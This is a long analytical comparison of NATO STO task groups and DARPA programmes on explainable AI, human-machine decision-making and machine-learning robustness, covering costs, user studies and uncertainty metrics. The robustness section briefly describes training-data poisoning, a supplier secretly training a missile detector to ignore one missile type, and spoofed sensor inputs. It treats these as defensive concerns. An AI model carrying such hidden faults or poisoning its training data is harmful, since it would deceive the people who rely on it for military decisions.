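All the inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration. A person-year costs $250,000, including salary, office, travel and the employer's overheads, and each group lasts three years. In a small group, eleven experts each give a tenth of their time, which makes 11 × 0.1 × 3 = 3.3 person-years, or about $0.8 million. In a large group, twenty experts each give a quarter of their time, which makes 15 person-years, or $3.75 million.

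The assumed group sizes are plausible. The STO's figures of about 5,000 participants and more than 400 activities imply an average of roughly twelve per activity, though some people may belong to several groups and the activities vary in kind. The share of working time each member gives is much less certain and matters more. A member who only attends two meetings a year gives far less than a tenth of their time, while one who runs experiments for the group may give more than a quarter.

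XAI's three budget figures for 2018 to 2020 total $62.3 million, of which $26.1 million was only a request. On these assumptions, three years of the programme cost roughly 17 to 75 times as much as a task group. Varying the cost of a person-year as well widens the range. At $400,000 per person-year, the large group costs $6 million and XAI about ten times as much. At $150,000, the small group costs about $0.5 million and XAI about 126 times as much. XAI costs far more than a task group under any reasonable estimate of the experts' time.

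In paid effort, a NATO task group is closer in scale to a single DARPA contract than to a whole DARPA programme. The Maryland team's $3.1 million for GARD falls within the estimated range for a task group, and BAE's $3.9 million for SABER is just above it. Comparing a task group with a single performer is also fairer because both usually pursue one line of work.

Under the same assumptions, the work of the STO's whole network of 5,000 participants would cost $125 million a year if they all gave a tenth of their time, and about $313 million if they gave a quarter. DARPA's 2025 budget was 14 to 35 times as large. This gap between the two organisations is somewhat smaller than the gap between XAI and a typical task group.

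### What the ratio leaves out

The biggest omission is the research that experts bring with them. A task group rarely pays for large new experiments. Its members draw on work that their countries have already funded, and their time on the group costs a small fraction of what that work did. Suppose each of the eleven experts in the small group comes from a $2 million national project with results relevant to the group's question. The group then draws on $22 million of research in addition to $0.8 million of its members' time, and XAI would have cost less than three times that total.

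Whether to count the $22 million depends on the purpose of the comparison. A government deciding whether to join a group can ignore it, because it has already spent its share and would have done so without the STO. Someone who wants to know what the findings in the group's report cost to establish should include it. A fair comparison would then also have to include the earlier research behind XAI, because DARPA's teams started from methods that universities and companies had developed with other money.

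Some research may count as both NATO's and DARPA's. If an American expert presents results from a DARPA programme to an STO group, DARPA has paid for part of what the group knows.

DARPA's programme figures also leave out mission support and headquarters management, which have separate budget lines. These came to about $139 million in 2025, according to the Department of War. That is a little over 3 per cent of what DARPA spent on research that year. At the same rate, XAI's share for three years would be about $2 million, which barely changes the cost of XAI but is more than twice the estimated cost of the small task group.

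The periods also differ. Adding the $11.1 million from 2017 brings XAI to $73.4 million over four fiscal years, while a task group normally ends after three years. The STO estimate has no separate allowance for hosting meetings, for the panel member who mentors the group or for the Paris office that handles its papers. These costs would raise the estimate, but to close the gap with XAI they would have to be several times larger than the cost of the experts' time.

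### What money buys, and what it does not

At $250,000 per person-year, $62.3 million pays for about 249 person-years, or 83 people working full time for three years. The small task group has the equivalent of 1.1 full-time people and the large one has five. Eighty-three people are enough for several competing teams and a common test, while five can review the evidence, agree on what it means and perhaps run one demonstration with equipment they already have.

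Continuity also costs money, since a testbed such as GARD's needs programmers to update and repair it. A DARPA performer can hire them under its contract, whereas an STO expert's employer may have more urgent work for that expert. DARPA's funding can also shrink, as XAI's budget did for 2019, but a team can plan around having less money. A task group may not know it has lost a member's help until that person stops coming to meetings.

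For a single nation, however, a task group can be good value. On the assumptions for the small group, sending one expert costs $75,000 over three years, and the nation receives a report to which ten others have contributed. A small country could not buy much machine-learning research for that sum. But each government also has a reason to contribute as little as possible, since a nation that sends a junior observer gets the same report as one that sends its best specialist. The United States pays for all of a DARPA programme, but other countries can use whatever its teams publish without contributing.

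More money would not give DARPA everything an STO task group has. The agency can hire researchers in eleven countries, but it cannot buy an allied government's candid account of how its own equipment fails. Governments usually want a similar account in return. An expert who has heard one in a task group can take it home to the ministry or laboratory that decides what to buy, and explain why the group reached its conclusions.

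## What has each learned about explaining a machine's decision to its user?

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA's XAI programme paid for twelve research teams and for user studies with about 12,700 participants. NATO's groups have based their conclusions about explanation mostly on research reviews and their members' combined judgement. Both bodies assumed that people make better decisions with an AI system when they understand the reasons for its outputs, but later experiments have only weakly supported this.

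### Three ways to explain a model

Eleven of the XAI teams built explainable systems. Five worked only on data analysis (such as answering questions about images), three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. The twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and its partners, studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

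When DARPA planned the programme, it expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate models were often large neural networks that nobody could explain, and the models people could follow were often less accurate. The agency wanted a range of methods so that later developers could choose the balance that suited their purpose. In its call for proposals, it suggested three approaches, which Gunning and Aha call deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction.

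Raytheon BBN Technologies and its partners used deep explanation in a system that answers questions about pictures. Deep explanation makes a neural network's internal features easier to interpret. The team matched individual neurons, the network's small computing units, to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons respond to a picture, the system can report that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It can also highlight the part of the picture that most influenced the answer, show similar cases from its training data and give reasons for rejecting other answers.

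The University of Texas at Dallas worked on interpretable models, which are built so that people can read them. One example is the decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, so the path through the tree explains the answer. The team used its models to recognise activities in cooking videos with written descriptions. Users could correct the model and add their own knowledge.

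Charles River Analytics used model induction to explain a neural network that detects pedestrians. This method infers a simpler model from experiments on an existing one. The researchers looked for the network's representations of concepts that a person would recognise. They added or removed each concept, recorded how the output changed, and turned the resulting map of causes and effects into a narrative for the user. The simpler model is an approximation, so its explanation may differ from what the network does.

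### How DARPA measured an explanation

IHMC described explanation as a series of effects on the user. The explanation that comes with a recommendation changes the user's mental model, or their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help them do the task and judge when to trust the system. Any of these steps can fail, so DARPA wanted the teams to measure each one separately.

| Measure | What researchers look for | Example with the truck classifier |
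|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users rate the explanation as clear and useful | An analyst likes the outline drawn around the truck |
| Mental model | Users can predict what the system will do and name its weaknesses | An analyst expects it to miss trucks on forest tracks |
| Task performance | Users make better decisions | An analyst passes on fewer false alarms |
| Trust | Users rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong | An analyst checks alerts from snowy areas more carefully |
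| Correctability | Users can find and correct errors | An analyst sends the missed trucks back for retraining |

DARPA treated correctability as extra credit. An explanation can easily score well on one of the other four measures and poorly on another, because an analyst may like it but learn nothing from it.

The evaluation plan had four test conditions. Some participants would use the explainable system with its explanations switched off, some with full explanations, and some with partial ones. Others would use a separate, up-to-date system that could not produce explanations. Comparing results with and without explanations isolates their effect, while partial explanations help to identify which features matter. The separate system shows whether making the model explainable reduced its performance. Without all of these comparisons, a team could mistake the effect of a better model for the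 effect of its explanations.

DARPA had also planned to end the programme by giving all the teams the same problems to solve, but dropped that plan. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers and the leader of the evaluation wrote that it had proved more valuable to try many approaches in many fields. The Naval Research Laboratory instead scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A high score meant the experiment was sound, whether or not the explanation worked. As a result, the programme produced many separate findings but no ranking of its eleven systems.

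### What the user studies found

Matt Turek, who took over XAI from David Gunning in 2019, divides the 12,700 participants into two groups in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. Researchers guided about 1,900 through a study, in person or by video call, and 10,800 worked through one alone, for instance on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The total covers many experiments on different systems. Few people on a general online marketplace are likely to be intelligence analysts or drone operators.

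Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the person to need help. Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting them took mental effort, which could make people perform worse. For these lessons, Turek cites a report on the first phase from May 2019, two years before the programme ended.

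Some of the clearest numerical gains came from using explanation methods without a human user. The University of California, Berkeley, developed Guided Zoom, a technique for telling apart very similar things, such as variants of the same aircraft. An explanation algorithm first finds the evidence in a picture that led the classifier to its answer. Guided Zoom then compares this with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can correct the answer if the two don't match.

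| Picture set | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy with Guided Zoom | Errors per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 177 → 150 |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 131 → 117 |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 125 → 111 |

These gains are modest, but they are evidence against the trade-off DARPA had expected between explainability and accuracy. The managers concluded in 2021 that explainability can sometimes improve accuracy, and suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what to learn. Guided Zoom does not show that a person would understand the classifier any better.

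A study with radiologists tested understanding more directly. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on an algorithm for detecting pneumothorax, a common battlefield injury in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. Their system explained each answer by showing examples of what it had learned. It chose them by Bayesian teaching, a method that looks for the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion, in this case about why the algorithm gave its answer.

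Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself, but gives no figures. In DARPA's terms, the radiologists had a successful mental model of the algorithm. This would help a patient only if the radiologist could also tell when the algorithm would be wrong.

### Oregon State's search for a better explanation

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how one team's thinking changed. Their team at Oregon State University wanted people with no training in AI to be able to say when they would let an AI play a strategy game for them.

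In their first experiment, 124 people watched an AI-controlled tank choose which quarter of a map to attack. One group received no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the AI focused on, a third saw bars showing the AI's expected reward for each choice, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the AI's choice, then saw it along with any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the AI worked.

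Only the group given both kinds of explanation, bars and maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given none. The bars helped more than the maps for predicting the next move, but success varied greatly between decisions in every group. The researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice. No single type of explanation suited everyone in every situation.

The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the AI because it had no coherent model of its own. They built another AI, for a game based on StarCraft II, that planned by predicting the results of its possible moves, much as a chess program does. Eleven students could explore these predictions as a branching tree, while eleven others used the same interface with an AI that did not look ahead. The students with the tree made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the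 explanations, and the others made 20. However, the groups were small, and some of these statements only described what was on the screen.

The researchers saw that the students had to invent a way to use the explanations as well as understand them. The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. The participant says what the AI should do next, watches what it does, explains why it did so and records any lessons. Making a prediction first discourages people from just going along with the AI.

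In the final experiment, all the participants had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 reports of problems in the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 from the others. They found significantly more of the AI's ten known flaws, and significantly more of their reports were correct. Since the explanations were the same, the improvement must have come from the procedure. The result is good evidence for using explanations to examine an AI before anyone relies on it, but an operator with seconds to act has no time for such a review.

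Researchers at Berkeley let people give written advice to a self-driving car, such as a rule about the road that the software had failed to learn. Turek reports that this raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did and also improved the car's safety.

### What fell short in XAI

The programme's managers acknowledge in the 2021 retrospective that the computer model of explanation DARPA had wanted from IHMC was "a bridge too far". IHMC produced descriptions of how explanation works, which the teams used to design their studies, but no model that could predict whether a given explanation would help.

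The managers also found no universal form of explanation. They compared the problem to a doctor having to explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. In 2021 no AI system could make that adjustment for a wide range of users. The managers still wanted ordinary developers to have better ways to measure whether an explanation works. They wrote that the most effective teams had combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, but that researchers often needed pushing to work outside their own field.

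### NATO's conclusions about explanation and human-machine teams

The STO has paid more attention to teams of people and machines than to a single user with a single system. Granak and colleagues call for explainable AI and also recommend that people and machines learn together to improve their joint performance. They note that AI systems are poor at inferring context, which they attribute to a shortage of labelled data from military settings. Until that changes, the person in the team has to supply the context. They drew these conclusions from a review of many activities and did not test them in a new experiment.

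Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues take a more sceptical view of explanation in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper for an STO meeting. Its seven contributors work in Canada and six European countries, mostly for defence research bodies and military academies. Visual analytics combines interactive graphics with data analysis so that a person can explore a large dataset, not just receive a result.

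They call explainable AI "often only a necessary crutch for the end user". They think users mostly want tools they can rely on without checking the reasoning behind every output. They make an exception for complex, high-stakes decisions, such as a medical diagnosis, where being able to question the system can save lives. In those cases, designers have to build explanation in from the beginning, because it cannot make an unreliable model reliable. Developers also cannot guarantee that a system will work correctly, since they often don't know how the armed forces will use it and may not be allowed to know.

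Lavigne and colleagues want displays that show how uncertain a result is and let users send corrections back to the AI. Their example is a cyber-defence tool that raises an alert and names the suspicious sign it detected, but leaves out the context an analyst needs to judge the alert. They present no experiment and list testing on military data and scenarios as future work. Berkeley's study of the self-driving car gives some support for letting users make corrections, at least as a way to increase trust.

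Other NATO work treats explanation as a small part of the larger question of human control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper building on about four years of work by task group HFM-330, lists performance, safety, legality and ethical commitments among the reasons for involving people. It predicts that many defence systems will divide functions between people and machines according to these aims.

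On 14 January 2026 the STO released a task group's report on meaningful human control, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group found broad agreement that such control is necessary but not on what it requires in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group argues that control depends on a whole system of people, technology and organisation. On this view, even an excellent explanation is of little use to an officer who lacks the time or authority to reject the machine's advice. This argument is mainly about what control means, so an experiment with one interface could not settle it.

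### Do explanations improve decisions?

Neither XAI's preference results nor NATO's recommendations show how much an explanation adds to the AI's answer. A person may do better with an explainable system simply because its answers are good. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier experiments. It drew on 33 studies in which people classified something, and measured the share of their decisions that were correct.

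Haag expressed the results as standardised mean differences. This measure divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores:

effect = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09. In a hypothetical case where people with plain advice get 70 per cent of decisions right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations would raise their average to 70.9 per cent.

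Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated how far weaknesses in each study's design could have distorted its results. In studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of explanations over plain advice was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. In those with a high risk, it was 0.28. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

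The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Highlighting the factors behind a prediction had an effect of 0.11, and showing similar examples 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, had an effect of −0.02. Oregon State had also found that none of its explanations worked best, although in a very different task.

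The meta-analysis mostly concerns a different question from XAI's more encouraging results, so it does not refute them. Haag excluded studies in which people tried to predict the AI's answer, as the radiologists did, and studies in which they saw explanations only after finishing a task. Oregon State's final experiment was about finding flaws in an AI, not classifying cases with its help. An average can also hide large differences. Haag cites two earlier experiments. In one, on medical images, people did better with explanations of why the AI gave its answer than with more complicated kinds. In the other, explanations of why the AI gave its answer sometimes led people to make worse investment decisions.

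*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such differences. It reanalyses two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people judge written text. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deception. They made little difference to judgements of whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little useful information that the participants did not already have. The paper proposes testing people without explanations first, finding out what information they miss, and choosing explanations that supply it.

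*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses 16 experimental conditions with explanations, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Even expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. Collecting the human and AI judgements independently and then combining them raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. A separate human opinion is valuable only if the person has some skill at the task, so this method did worse in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

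### Explanations that language models write

Most of the XAI teams had to build special systems to produce explanations, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a fluent one on request. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory and the other researchers work at universities.

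The researchers recruited 320 people online. Half judged from a short description whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One group in each half saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The model was right about 67 to 69 per cent of the time on students and 72 to 76 per cent on incomes.

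Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever their style, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. A further analysis showed that this had not helped them because explanations increased their willingness to follow wrong predictions at least as much as their willingness to follow right ones. Participants without explanations were better at telling good predictions from bad.

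The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. About 30 per cent of the people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23 per cent of those who read persuasive explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared. The researchers generated explanations with newer models but did not test them on people, though they did not expect very different results.

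This study conflicts with Turek's lesson that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. So does *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people solved visual reasoning puzzles with AI predictions and then explanations, some from a language model. When the prediction was wrong, participants were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 per cent. The study found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

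Differences in the kind of explanation may account for some of the conflict. A heat map can expose a mistake, for instance by showing that a classifier relied on the concrete instead of the truck. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the model had to state its prediction before giving reasons. Readers therefore saw a case for an answer the model had already given, and could not check whether those reasons had produced it. This is a particular weakness for military users, since a well-written justification may make a false alarm harder to dismiss.

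Information about uncertainty has a better record. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by three of them in which people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a prediction was. This supports Lavigne and colleagues' recommendation that displays communicate uncertainty. Such information also helps the user more directly than reasons do, because the user has to decide how far to rely on a particular answer.

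### In the Moment and decisions without a right answer

All of these experiments could count mistakes because each question had a correct answer. Military medics sometimes face decisions on which even experts disagree, such as which of two badly wounded people to treat first. DARPA launched a programme for such decisions called In the Moment, managed by Turek (DARPA, 2022). It measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of trusted people, which DARPA calls alignment.

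Turek had sketched the idea in the 2021 slides with an example from medical imaging. Several radiologists may outline the same tumour differently, and an evaluator can compare an algorithm with the whole range of their outlines without declaring one correct. For decisions, researchers give people and algorithms the same scenarios and describe each decision-maker by a set of attributes, such as willingness to take risks. An alignment score then measures how similar the algorithm's attributes are to the person's.

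In the Moment also defines trust more specifically than XAI did. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek defines it as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. XAI aimed to help users understand a system well enough to know when to rely on it, while In the Moment examines whether they will delegate a decision to a system that shares their priorities.

DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to identify and measure the attributes of human decision-makers, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of medical triage scenarios for this kind of work. Each scenario has background, a question and several possible decisions, with labels marking decisions as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. An algorithm meant to imitate a cautious medic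 should pick the cautious option.

Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes how the company's software judges options and chooses among them in separate steps. A language model scores every option against the attributes and records its reasoning. A statistical procedure then selects the option that best fits the person the system is meant to resemble. The user can still read an explanation, but the programme's central measure is delegation.

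McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- how much a medic considers whether patients were to blame for the situation
- how much a medic favours patients from their own unit
- how much weight a medic gives to personal safety
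- whether a medic goes to look for more casualties or stays with the current ones

Each participant then saw decisions by an AI aligned with their own attributes, by an ordinary AI and by a misaligned one, and rated how much they trusted each.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to decision-makers whose choices resembled their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers tested one attribute at a time and 0.23 when they tested several together. Both correlations were statistically significant but weak, since alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The result was stronger when participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the ordinary one, and they chose the aligned AI 85 per cent of the time.

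The test made medics choose one of the two, so that figure does not mean they would hand over 85 per cent of their decisions. DARPA does aim to increase delegation to AI, from 60 per cent of human decisions in the first phase to 85 per cent, according to Kitware. The agency had planned to spend the second phase on triage after mass-casualty events. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the phase, which began in April 2025, instead extends the work to cybersecurity.

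The main objection to this approach is that people may trust a system for bad reasons. A medic who favours casualties from their own unit may prefer an AI that does the same, and the AI would then score highly on alignment for sharing the medic's bias. DARPA's emphasis on trusted decision-makers partly answers this, but somebody still has to decide whose priorities the AI should copy. Alignment also does not prevent ordinary mistakes. An AI with the right priorities can misread an injury, and the medic would need some other way to notice.

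In October 2025 the UK defence laboratory Dstl used DARPA's methods in trials with British military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics first worked through scenarios at a desk and in virtual reality so that researchers could measure their priorities. They then reviewed decisions by an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would delegate to that "medic". They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The trial can therefore show whether medics prefer to delegate to someone who shares their priorities, but not whether they would be equally willing if they knew a machine was deciding.

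## How has NATO's research defined and measured robustness?

Allies need to agree on what makes a machine-learning model robust, and how to measure it, before they can rely on each other's models. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, the prize-winning STO symposium paper by a multinational team, addresses both questions. Hybrid warfare combines cyber, electronic and information operations, and its targets range from military equipment to public opinion. An opponent may tamper with a model or its data long before any fighting starts.

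### The task group behind the paper

The paper's abstract sets out the aims of an unnamed task group, almost certainly IST-169, which Granak and colleagues list as "Robustness and Accountability in Machine Learning Systems". The abstract repeats, in places almost word for word, the IST-144 conclusions that led the STO to set up IST-169. One is that there is too little research on how to build more robust systems, which might require fundamental changes in training and testing.

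Specialists raised similar concerns at two STO meetings. At IST-160, held in 2017 and 2018, they could not say how to verify a system that keeps adapting to data and might meet a wide variety of situations. They also warned that an opponent could poison a training set with false examples that are hard to detect. Participants in IST-173, which ended in 2020, recommended robustness and accountability as one of four areas for further research.

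IST-169 began in June 2018. Its members planned to review the state of the art, study ways of manipulating machine-learning systems and look at how different nations' systems would work together. They also wanted to know whether armed forces could check commercial products against military criteria, and which criteria should be compulsory.

The abstract illustrates the need for such a check with the question of whether someone could train a missile detector to ignore one type of missile without the customer noticing. If a test contains 10,000 recordings of missiles and only 20 are of that type, missing all 20 lowers accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. Inspecting the model may not help either, because it can be too large and complex for anyone to find the fault. The group therefore planned to examine how suppliers should train their models and what they should document for customers.

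An opponent could feed fake sensor data even to a carefully trained system, so the researchers wanted sensor inputs to be hard to predict, which would make a convincing fake harder to prepare. For accountability, they also wanted systems to keep a record of each decision. Most models could not supply one because they gave users only an answer.

Granak and colleagues expected the group to finish in June 2022 and then publish a final technical report. Most STO reports require a login, so the symposium paper is the easiest way for outsiders to learn about the group's thinking.

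### An existing definition

The researchers adopted a definition of robustness from a draft standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC published the standard in 2022. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a system is robust under this definition if it can maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances".

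This choice was sensible for a group interested in commercial products, because a supplier and a defence ministry can work from the same standard. It also meant that the nations did not have to negotiate the wording. The STO had no agreed AI vocabulary of its own, and a NATO definition that differed from the industry's would have added another term to translate.

The words "any circumstances" are difficult to apply, however, because testers cannot try every condition. They have to choose some and report how much performance the system loses in each. The truck classifier, for example, loses 3 percentage points in haze and 38 in snow.

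The definition also refers to keeping a level of performance, however low that level is. A program that labels pictures by tossing a coin is right half the time in sunshine, in snow or under attack, so it counts as perfectly robust even though it is useless. Testers therefore have to report the level of performance as well as how much it drops when conditions change. The appliedAI Institute describes a trade-off between the highest accuracy on a test set and robustness in the real world, so a buyer may have to accept a slightly lower score in clear weather for a much better one in snow.

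### A broad idea of a metric

In mathematics, a metric is a measure of distance that obeys strict rules. For example, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. The researchers defined the word more broadly so that they could include accuracy, which is not a distance, and some standard ways of comparing two sets of probabilities, which give different results depending on which set comes first.

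The disadvantage is that two nations can each report a legitimate robustness metric and still be unable to tell whose model is better. One might report that its model is 85 per cent accurate in haze, and the other that its model's average uncertainty is 0.4 bits.

### Six conditions that can make a model fail

The paper divides "any circumstances" into six conditions. The table gives an example and one commonly used measure for each.

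| Condition | Example with the truck classifier | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain data | A dark rectangle under trees could be a truck or a shed | Entropy, and how well stated confidence matches results |
| Unfamiliar but consistent inputs | New photographs of the same kinds of vehicle and landscape | Accuracy on pictures kept out of training |
| Inputs outside the training population | Pictures from a heat camera, when all the training pictures came from an ordinary one | Share of such pictures that the system flags as strange |
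| Little data | Only 40 labelled photographs of a new enemy vehicle | Accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows |
| Novel situations | An opponent starts to move missiles in delivery vans | Performance lost before the system adapts |
| Adversarial action | A crew paints the roof of its truck | Accuracy under a stated attack |

These categories overlap. A truck with a painted roof is an adversarial input and may also lie outside the training population. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. More photographs of the same landscape will improve accuracy on ordinary new pictures but do little against the painted roof.

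### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's uncertainty may come from the data or from the model itself. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible chance. If half of all dark rectangles under trees are trucks and half are sheds, even a perfect model could only assign each a probability of 50 per cent, however many such pictures it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. A model trained without any pictures of trucks in snow is uncertain about them for this reason, and training it on snowy pictures would help.

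One way to separate the two is to train several models and see whether they agree. The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a model gives a probability *p* that a picture shows a truck, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is 1 bit at 50 per cent, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and falls to zero when the model is certain either way. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two:

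epistemic = *H*(average *p*) − average of *H*(*p*)

The following table applies this to three pairs of models.

| Each model's probability of a truck | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An analyst who receives only the average sees 50 per cent for both of the first two pairs, although they call for different responses. When both models give 50 per cent, the picture is ambiguous to both, so the analyst needs a better picture or another sensor. When one gives 90 per cent and the other 10, at least one of them has not learned something that the other may have learned, so the analyst should find out which was trained on more pictures of that kind.

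This matters for a coalition, where each nation may have trained its model separately. Suppose one ally trained its classifier on snowy forests and another on dry farmland, and a drone then photographs a vehicle in snow. If the allies share only a combined score, they can't see that the models disagree and that the first is the one to trust. They need to share each model's probabilities and a description of its training data.

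The method's main weakness is that it can miss an error that both models make. If the picture shown to the pair that agree on 99 per cent is of a shed that an opponent has disguised as a truck, both models are wrong and the calculation still gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so three allies who each adapt the same commercial model may mistake agreement between their versions for independent confirmation when it is closer to a single model's result.

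"Irreducible" here means only that more pictures of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty. A heat sensor might remove it by distinguishing a truck with a warm engine from a shed when an ordinary camera could not.

These calculations also assume that a model is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. To measure calibration error, testers can group the model's answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 per cent of them right, then gives another 400 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. Its average calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points. If one ally's model is well calibrated and another's is overconfident,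 averaging their scores gives the overconfident model too much influence.

### Familiar, strange and scarce data

A single accuracy figure can mislead even when the test pictures are new but resemble the training data, which is the easiest condition to test. If a classifier labels 980 of 1,000 such pictures correctly, its true accuracy on similar pictures is probably within about one percentage point of 98 per cent. If only 20 of the 1,000 show a vehicle partly under trees, and the classifier gets 18 of those right, it scores 90 per cent on them. But with so few pictures, its true accuracy on partly hidden vehicles could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent, a range too wide to be much use to a commander who cares mostly about such vehicles.

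In March 2021, ISO/IEC published an overview of methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2021). A second part, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and ISO/IEC drafted a third on statistical methods. These documents give a nation more detailed procedures than a definition can.

The safest response to a picture from outside the training population is often to give it no label. A detector can score how strange each picture is, for example by measuring how far its internal features lie from those of the training pictures. Suppose testers choose a cut-off score at which the detector accepts 95 per cent of ordinary pictures, and find that it flags 70 per cent of strange ones. In a batch of 10,000 pictures of which 100 are strange, it flags 70 of those and misses 30. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary pictures, so about seven out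 of eight warnings are false. A stricter cut-off would catch more strange pictures but produce even more false warnings.

Defence projects often lack training data because labelled photographs of opponents' new equipment are hard to obtain. Testers can measure the effect of having little data by training a model on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, then 4,000, and plotting the errors. If errors halve each time the data quadruples, a model with a 10 per cent error rate at 1,000 examples would need 16,000 to reach 2.5 per cent. A buyer can use this curve to help decide whether collecting more data is worthwhile. Granak and colleagues reported in 2022 that too little research had been done on how much labelled data a given problem requires.

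Researchers in an earlier STO workshop, HFM-220, used machine learning to make a computer-controlled opponent in simulated air combat adapt to new conditions, but they had no solid data on how the real opponent behaved. They saw a risk that trainee pilots would learn to beat an opponent unlike the real one. The specialists at IST-160 suggested filling such gaps with simulated data, but cautioned that its statistics have to match those of real data. A model trained on simulated trucks may do well on tests in the same simulator but badly on real trucks.

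### Novel situations and adversarial action

In a novel situation, each input may look ordinary. For example, a detector for unusual images would not flag a delivery van that now carries missiles. Somebody has to notice the change and retrain the model, but Granak and colleagues describe existing methods as slow to train and therefore slow to adapt to fast-changing threats.

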